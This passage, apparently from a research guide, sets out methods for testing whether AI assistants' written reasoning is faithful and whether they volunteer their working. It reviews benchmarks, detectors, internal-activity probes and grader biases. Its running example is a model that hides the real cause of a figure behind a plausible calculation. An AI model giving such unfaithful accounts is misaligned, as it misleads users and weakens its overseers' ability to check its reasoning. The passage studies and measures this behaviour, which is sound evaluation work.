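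If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. The steps may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have missed the relevant knowledge, or the model may be able to reach the answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their measure as a lower bound on how often the reasoning is faithful. They also found that the steps that most affected the models' answers were not the ones people found plausible, so an evaluator can't identify the important steps by reading them.

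The method suits facts better than estimates. A model may store the fact that heaters often draw 1.5 kW, and a researcher can try to remove it. The six-hour estimate may not be stored anywhere, because the model can generate it while writing. The final stage also requires the model to answer without written steps, so the test is unsuitable for calculations the model can do only by writing them out.

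### How well detectors match human judgement

To compare these methods, researchers need examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* provides more than 1,000, covering logic, factual questions, mathematics and biology. The examples come from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two experts labelled every example separately, discussed the ones they disagreed on or felt unsure about, then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't settle, which helps explain why their final agreement was high (between 81.0 and 97.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance). They judged about 23% of the chains with correct answers to be unfaithful and about 48% of the chains with wrong answers to be faithful, so accuracy is a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness.

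The experts could not see inside the models, so they looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps, contradictions and arguments that seemed to start from the answer. A heater reply that did not disclose the neighbour but had perfect arithmetic would show none of these signs and would probably have passed. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, which concerns what actually produced the answer, from observable faithfulness, which requires reasoning to be logical, supported by evidence and consistent with the answer. The labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* are meant to capture causal faithfulness but rest on signs of observable faithfulness.

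The researchers tested eleven detectors, including random guessing. The table shows results for some of them on the mathematics questions. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most of the unfaithful examples and raises few false alarms.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 37.4 | 40.7 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
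| Add a mistake to the steps | 66.7 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| Remove steps | 46.2 | 22.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |
| Force an early answer | 53.3 | 28.6 | 10.7 | 30.3 |
| AI judge of each step | 70.3 | 72.3 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| AI judge of the whole chain | 67.8 | 73.3 | 54.5 | 41.6 |

AI judges generally did best across the four subjects, but on biology questions answered by Gemini, removing steps scored 66.7 and the better judge scored 42.5. The judges had an advantage because they read the same text as the experts and looked for similar signs. A test that detected a real mismatch that wasn't visible in the text would lose points for disagreeing with the experts' labels.

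In mathematics, adding a mistake to the displayed steps worked almost as well as a judge for two of the four models. Each step in a calculation tends to depend on the one before, so a change usually carries through to the answer. In factual questions, the altered sentence may have been unimportant. This is some reason to use editing tests on figures.

The researchers conclude that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect in more advanced models, but the table only weakly supports this. Random guessing also scores much lower on the two commercial models, probably because they produced fewer unfaithful examples, and rare cases lower F1 for every detector. The judge that evaluates the whole chain beats random guessing by about 30 points for Llama and 28 for Gemini.

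### Reading internal activity

The methods from Anthropic's addition study could in principle show directly whether a step took place. But Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the methods captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what they showed might be an artefact of the tools. People needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, so an evaluator couldn't do this for thousands of replies.

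Newer methods automate much of this testing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the activity at each layer into the words it makes the model more likely to write. They compare faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question to find words that distinguish the two. For a new piece of reasoning, they measure how strongly the activity promotes those words at different layers and points in the text, and a simple classifier uses the pattern to label the reasoning faithful or unfaithful.

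In faithful reasoning, the activity stayed connected to words about the question's context, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. In unfaithful reasoning, the connection to the context faded early, and words about explaining and reporting dominated. That would fit a model that had already settled on an answer and was writing a justification, though it doesn't prove it.

Wang and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples. Guessing scores 50%. Their method averaged 74.9% with a Qwen3 model and 73.7% with Llama 3.1, compared with 65.5% and 64.4% for the best alternatives. An AI judge averaged only about 57% with Qwen3, even though AI judges had done best in *FaithCoT-Bench*. The two projects used different judges and metrics, so their results don't establish how reliable AI judges are in general.

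A detector with 75% accuracy isn't reliable enough to label individual replies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unfaithful and the detector is right 75% of the time on both kinds. It will flag 75 of the unfaithful replies and 225 of the faithful ones, so three out of four warnings will be false. Such a detector can help people choose which replies to examine, but the assistant shouldn't show users the results.

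The labels also limit the classifier. Four of the five datasets come from *FaithCoT-Bench*, where human readers judged whether the text was faithful. From those datasets, the classifier learned which internal patterns accompany text that readers found unfaithful, so it may have learned little about unfaithful reasoning that looks flawless.

### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Researchers disagree about how these results bear on written reasoning in general. In a revised version of a 2025 paper, Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They want each step to matter to the answer, the answer to depend on the steps, the account to include every critical cause, and the reasoning to be sound.

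The researchers are worried because many others already rely on a model's displayed reasoning. Of 1,000 recent papers about such reasoning, 21.7% built methods or safety arguments on the assumption that it reflects what the model did, as did 14 of the 35 medical papers. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall percentage is approximate, although the researchers added checks for medicine and the other high-stakes fields.

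Zaman and Srivastava reply that critics rely too heavily on planted hints. A model computes many things at once, and a short text has to leave some out, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They offer three kinds of evidence.

Their first point is that tests disagree. The hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning from three small models as unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced that reasoning with dots, more than 20% of answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had some effect on the answers. In most settings the majority of answers stayed the same, which also gives the critics some support.

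Their second is that a model that omits a hint once may mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses in which the model switched to the suggested answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For a Gemma model and a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses. For hints in the formatting or in hidden data, it barely rose in the small models.

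Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model often had the hint in its reasoning but left it out for brevity. Repetition alone could also produce much of this pattern. If each response had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 81%. With a 0.1% chance per response, it would be only 1.6%, and the curve would look flat. The heater user also receives only one reply, so a mention of the neighbour in a response the assistant never sent doesn't help them.

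Their third kind of evidence, *causal mediation analysis*, is the most convincing. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the written steps. In a made-up heater example, the probability of answering $184 might be:

| Neighbour's bill in the question | Steps the model is given | Probability of $184 |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the bill | 20% |
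| Yes | Written without the bill | 30% |
| No | Written after seeing the bill | 70% |

Adding only the bill raises the probability by 10 points, which is the direct effect. Adding only the steps written after seeing the bill raises it by 50 points, which is the indirect effect. Most of the neighbour's influence would therefore come through the steps, even if they never mentioned the neighbour. Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects for all three small models with the professor's suggestion, and in several tests with larger models.

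This is good evidence that the steps are not always added after the fact. But in the heater example, the model calculated $184 from six hours a day, and it chose six hours because of the neighbour. An account that leaves out the neighbour describes the multiplication faithfully but omits the reason for its most important input, so the user would still have a complaint.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, though they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. When the steps shown for a figure leave out a cause, the omission matters in practice if knowing the cause would change what the reader does. The assistant can harmlessly leave out how the network multiplied 1,080 by 0.17, but omitting the neighbour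 could mislead a reader who wanted an independent estimate.

Some researchers argue that on hard problems the written reasoning is part of the computation, because the model can't reach the answer without it. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. The heater calculation is probably too easy for this argument to apply. A strong model could estimate the cost without writing anything, so a long chain of steps doesn't show that the model needed them.

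### Which tests to run first

An evaluator who can only send questions and read replies should start with the cheapest tests and repeat each of the later ones many times:

1. Recompute the displayed steps with a program, and compare any claim to have searched or run code with the log, if there is one.
2. Change an input that should affect the answer, then one that shouldn't, such as the neighbour's bill.
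3. Ask the question in opposite forms, and look for assumptions that change to suit each one.
4. Suggest an answer, and count how often the model adopts it without saying so. Include suggestions that make no difference, to catch a model that credits everything.
5. Return an altered result from a tool, if the evaluator controls the application.

Someone with access to the hidden reasoning or the model's internals should run the same tests first, because they are cheap and their failures are easy to understand. The further tests are:

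1. Compare the displayed steps with the hidden reasoning, looking for inputs and doubts that appear in only one of them.
2. Edit an assumption in the hidden reasoning, and check that both the answer and the displayed steps follow.
3. Use mediation analysis to measure how much of a known influence passes through the steps.
4. Use a detector based on internal activity to select further replies for people to examine.
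5. Unlearn a step when the answer depends on a stored fact and the result is important enough to justify the effort.

The evaluator can stop at the first clear failure. If the assumed hours rise and fall with the neighbour's bill but the reply never mentions the neighbour, the reply is unfaithful regardless of later test results. If the assistant passes every test, the evaluator should report which influences and edits the tests covered, because an untested influence could still affect the hours.

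## Testing whether the assistant shows working at the right times

An assistant could pass every test of faithfulness and still show its working to the wrong people. It might explain each step of a conversion to the runner who asked about 26.2 miles, but give only "about $184" to the heater user with a $250 limit. To test for this, an evaluator has to decide which questions call for working, then count how often the assistant shows it for those questions and for others.

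### Prompts that differ in one respect

If the evaluator compares a question about heaters with one about marathons, the replies could differ because of the subject, the wording or the difficulty. Pairs of prompts avoid this problem when they match in everything except one detail:

| What differs | Reply needs working | Reply does not need working |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The user will buy the heater if it costs less than $250 a winter to run | The limit is $500 |
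| Ambiguity | "My car does 40 miles to the gallon. What is that in litres per 100 km?" | The user writes "US gallon" |
| Source of an input | The user has a $250 limit and gives only the power rating | The user also gives the hours, the days and the price from a bill |
| Request for brevity | The user has a $250 limit | The user has the same limit and adds "just the number" |

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes this kind of test for other tasks. An expert makes a small change to a test item, such as replacing one word, so that the correct answer changes.

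The evaluator also needs pairs in which the correct behaviour stays the same. Anthropic uses such pairs to test Claude for political bias. It sends requests on one topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether Claude treats them differently. In the heater example, one prompt could mention that the heater costs $250 to buy, which doesn't affect the hours of use. This would catch a model that adds an assumption whenever it sees "$250". The test should also use subjects and wordings that did not appear in training.

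### Labelling the prompts

People should label whether each prompt calls for working before they see any reply, because a neat calculation may persuade them that the user needed it. They should have the calculation's inputs and plausible ranges, since they can't tell from the question alone that more than eight hours a day would exceed the budget. They should also record which part of the working the user needs. Otherwise an assistant could get credit for citing the electricity price without stating the hours it assumed.

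Labellers will disagree about some prompts, such as one from a parent who asks for a medicine dose and wants "just the number". The evaluator can give these prompts a third label, "either is fine", and leave them out of the main scores, but should report how many there were.

The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

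Suppose two people agree on 85% of the prompts. If each marks half of the prompts as needing working, they would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is 0.70. If each marks only a tenth, chance agreement is 82% and κ falls to 0.17. The evaluator should therefore report both percentage agreement and κ. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a similar gap when comparing 21 AI graders with human experts. On one widely used set of comparisons, 85% agreement corresponded to a κ of about 0.48.

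Two raters can also agree and both be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters scored the answers of five AI models and reached a κ of 0.853 on whether an answer was correct. Under the written rules, a reply that only asked for missing information counted as neither right nor wrong. Both raters had scored 19 such replies and marked all of them wrong. A later review changed 247 labels. A third person who checks a sample of labels against the rules can catch this kind of mistake, which κ cannot detect.

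### Recall and precision

*Recall* is the share of prompts needing working for which the assistant showed it. *Precision* is the share of displayed working that the user needed. Suppose a test has 100 prompts of each kind, arranged in pairs:

| Assistant | Shows working when needed | Shows working when not needed | Recall | Precision | Pairs with both replies right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 85 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 85% | 68% | 45 to 60 |
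| Always shows it | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Shows it once | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1% | 100% | 1 |

The selective assistant showed its working 125 times, and 85 of those were needed, so its precision was 68%. An assistant can get perfect recall by always showing its working, or perfect precision by showing it once in an obvious case, so neither number is enough alone. Both strategies score poorly in the last column, because an assistant has to treat the two prompts in a pair differently to get them both right.

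Precision also depends on the mix of prompts. If only 100 of 1,000 real questions need working, the selective assistant would show it for 85 of those and 360 of the others, and its precision would drop to 19% with no change in its behaviour. The evaluator should therefore also report the 40% rate of unneeded working, which does not depend on the mix. Because of chance, a recall of 85% measured on 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 91%.

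Some replies ask a question instead of stating an assumption. For the heater, "How many hours a day will you run it?" may be the better reply. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, grades separately whether a reply asks for clarification, gives an answer or refuses, so one reply can be marked as both answering and asking. An evaluator can use the same categories and report recall with and without the questions.

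### The closest existing test

No published benchmark appears to measure when assistants volunteer the working behind a derived figure. The closest is an experiment by Sadi and colleagues, who wrote each of 142 factual questions in a clear form and a vague one. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers the vague version has to assume which chief the user means.

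The five models answered 471 of the 710 vague prompts, but they stated what they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of those answers (5.7%). They got 52.0% of the answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear versions. They hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers to vague prompts and 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones.

In most of the other 239 cases, the models asked for the missing information. If all 239 count as asking, recall for asking was 34%, or 37% if the 27 stated assumptions also count. Precision was high, because the models failed to answer only 12 of the 710 clear prompts. The models rarely asked unnecessarily, but they too often didn't ask when information was missing.

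An assistant might do better or worse with figures. The questions were mostly trivia, and a missing name often leaves no sensible assumption to state, whereas six hours a day is at least a reasonable guess for a missing figure. Sadi and colleagues also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged them from mentioning assumptions. The researchers found the 27 cases by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some. All five models have downloadable weights, and none is among today's strongest.

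### Planting errors to see whether readers catch them

High recall and precision show that the assistant agrees with the labellers, but the labellers may have chosen working that helps nobody. The reader experiments described earlier give reason to worry about this. An evaluator can check by planting errors in replies:

1. Write correct replies, then make wrong versions of some of them. One version of the heater reply might use the price for all customers (a wrong input), another might lose a 10 in the multiplication (a wrong step), and another might take 11 cents from an outdated page (a bad source).
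2. Prepare every reply with and without its working. The figure must be the same in both.
3. Assign readers at random to one version of each reply.
4. Record whether they accept the figure, what they think is wrong with it, and how long they take.

An invented source for a correct price needs separate treatment, since the bare reply then contains no error to catch.

The readers will not own the heater, so they need something to check the reply against, such as a sample electricity bill and a description of the household's habits. Zhou and colleagues used nine kinds of error in their arithmetic solutions, including wrong units, missing steps and numbers that did not match the question. A heater trial could use some of the same errors.

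Someone should also confirm that readers could catch each error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 of the scores that an AI system had given to teaching videos, then asked 12 experts how much they agreed with the scores. The researchers screened out errors that needed outside knowledge or had no clear right answer, discarding eight of the 34. The experts' ratings would rank a randomly chosen sound score above a randomly chosen altered one about 77% of the time.

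The trial needs correct replies as well as wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people work with AI, warns that counting only the errors caught rewards suspicion. It recommends including statements that are surprising but true. A standard measure of how well readers tell wrong figures from right ones is *sensitivity*, written d′:

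d′ = z(share of wrong figures rejected) − z(share of right figures rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table gives invented results for three kinds of working. The last column puts each result into the earlier rule for deciding when to volunteer working, with the same one-in-ten chance of error, $1,000 loss and $100 gain:

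| What readers see | Wrong figures rejected | Right figures rejected | d′ | Benefit over no working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No working | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | – |
| Working that helps | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | $20.00 |
| Working that raises suspicion | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | $2.00 |
| Working that reassures | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | −$5.50 |

Readers catch half of the errors in both the second and third rows. But in the third row they also reject many correct figures, and the $2 benefit is barely enough to offset the time spent reading. In the last row, d′ is slightly higher than when no working is shown, yet readers are worse off because they are more willing to accept everything.

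The time readers take can also be a misleading measure. In *HoT* (2025), readers checked AI answers with or without highlights that linked the reasoning to facts in the question. With highlights, they decided almost 25% faster and recognized 84.5% of the correct answers as correct, compared with 78.8% without them, but they did worse on the wrong answers. A trial that measured only speed and performance on correct answers would have missed this drawback.

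The evaluator also has to choose how many replies are wrong. Readers who meet errors half the time may become more alert than they would be at home, but rarer errors require a larger trial. The trial needs about 93 judgments of wrong replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 30% to 50%. If one reply in ten is wrong, each group needs about 930 judgments in total, and more if each person judges several replies. Readers' existing opinions also matter, so the evaluator can ask for their own rough estimates before showing them the reply. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's conclusion trusted it and tended to miss errors planted in its reasoning.

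A trial of individual replies can't show what happens when readers get used to an assistant that chooses when to volunteer its working. To test this, the evaluator should give one group of readers an assistant that always shows working, another group one that never does, and a third the selective assistant. A fourth group could see working at random, as often as the third group does. Comparing these last two groups would show whether the assistant's choices help or whether only the amount of working matters.

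Two experiments suggest what such a comparison might find. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), people's decisions were right 77.2% of the time without support and about 80.5% when they always saw a set of possible answers. One selective method reached the same accuracy by showing the set in half of the cases. When cases were chosen at random, accuracy reached that level only if the set was shown in all of them.

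*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that poorly placed expressions of doubt do harm. When researchers put expressions of doubt on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the AI partner chose where to express doubt, 13 of the 42 turns it chose were correct, and acceptance of those correct turns dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong turns it failed to flag rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing warning as a good sign, although a change that small may be due to chance. Stating an assumption next to a figure is milder than expressing doubt, so showing unneeded working may do less harm.

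### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

Trials with readers are too slow to repeat for every new version of a model, so developers also need automatic grading. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a useful example that OpenAI published in March 2026. The evaluation uses 596 short conversations to test how well models follow the Model Spec. The conversations cover 225 focus areas, each based on one important clause of the document.

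Every prompt comes with a short rubric that describes a compliant reply. To check a rubric, the researchers wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and confirmed that the rubric gave the same verdicts. The test then runs as follows:

1. The model replies to the prompt.
2. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and gives the reply a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times.
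3. The median of the five scores becomes the final score.
4. A final score of 6 or 7 counts as compliant, and anything lower does not.

Scores of 7, 6, 6, 5 and 3 have a median of 6, so that reply would pass. The median removes the effect of an occasional odd score, but not of a bias that affects all five. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the instructions that accompany the code, the researchers collected 20 replies to each prompt for their published results.

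| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and was also the grader. AI graders sometimes favour their own writing, so its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is weak evidence that it follows the rules better. Guo and Wolfe point out that some of the improvement since GPT-4o may come from changes to the Model Spec after OpenAI trained the older models.

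Guo and Wolfe add that the prompts are few for such a broad document, are mostly simple everyday requests, and leave out images and tasks in which a model acts as an agent. The overall percentages do not weight prompts by how important or common they are, so they advise comparing models section by section. For example, in OpenAI's sample run of the code, GPT-4o-mini scored 62% overall but only 39% in the section on doing the best work.

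These results are almost no help in judging whether a model shows its working without being asked. The 596 prompts cover 225 focus areas, an average of fewer than three per area, which is far too few to estimate recall or precision for one habit. A model could score 87% overall and never mention a decisive assumption. OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec since March, and the published results include no GPT-6 model.

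The method would still work well here. An evaluator could write a rubric for each prompt in a pair, such as "states the assumed hours" for the user with a $250 limit and "gives the cost without listing assumptions" for the user with a $500 limit. The evaluator could then compare the grader's judgments with human labels on sample replies to check whether it applies both rubrics correctly.

### Errors by the grader

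A grader that scores long answers higher would be especially harmful here, because replies with working are longer. It would reward an assistant that always shows its working, which would hide the assistant's low precision.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five models prefer longer answers when grading, using 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing, so a fair grader should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues tested the same models by measuring the correlation between length and verdict in ordinary pairs of answers.

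| Grader | Bias score with padded answers | Correlation in ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Three of the graders clearly favoured padding, even though the correlations suggest that length doesn't affect any grader's scores. Padded pairs are the better check because ordinary answers also differ in quality, which can hide a bias. In the heater example, the evaluator could add two sentences of general advice about saving energy to a reply and see whether the grade rises.

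The evaluator should also remove something necessary, such as the assumed hours, and check that the grade falls. When Soumik cut answers short, all five graders preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The evaluator should test formatting separately, because four of the five graders strongly preferred headings and lists to the same content in plain prose (+0.40 to +0.76). They might therefore favour working in a table over the same working in a sentence.

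Showing working can also make a grader too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught nearly every planted error whether or not the recommendation came with an account of how the assistant had checked it. But as that account became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Two Claude models barely changed. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced the false rejections, so a grader that checks figures should receive a source label for each input.

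Hou and colleagues found that telling a grader to ignore length has little effect. A specific rubric may help more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small models showed no length bias when they graded exam answers with a detailed rubric, but without one, scores rose and graders diverged. A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. *NoeVera* (2026), which describes an AI research system, removed six grading criteria that rewarded using a tool instead of using evidence correctly. It also adjusted scores statistically for length, which made almost no difference in that case. The same adjustment would be risky when testing whether an assistant volunteers its working, because it could cancel the credit for stating an assumption the user needed.

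A grader model from another company can reveal problems that the first grader misses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check of 250 prompts with GPT-5, which sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even though one had not engaged with the request. But two graders can share a bias, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among graders is no substitute for labels that people have checked.

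With such labels, the evaluator can correct the final scores. Suppose an AI grader produced the counts of 85 and 40 in the earlier example, and people's labels show that it recognises 95% of replies with working but also reports working in 20% of replies without it. If t is the true share of replies with working, the grader reports a share of 0.95t + 0.20(1 − t). Setting this equal to 0.85 and then to 0.40 gives true shares of about 87% and 27%. The assistant's precision is then about 76%, not 68%, because the grader mistook padding for working in many of the replies it counted against the assistant.
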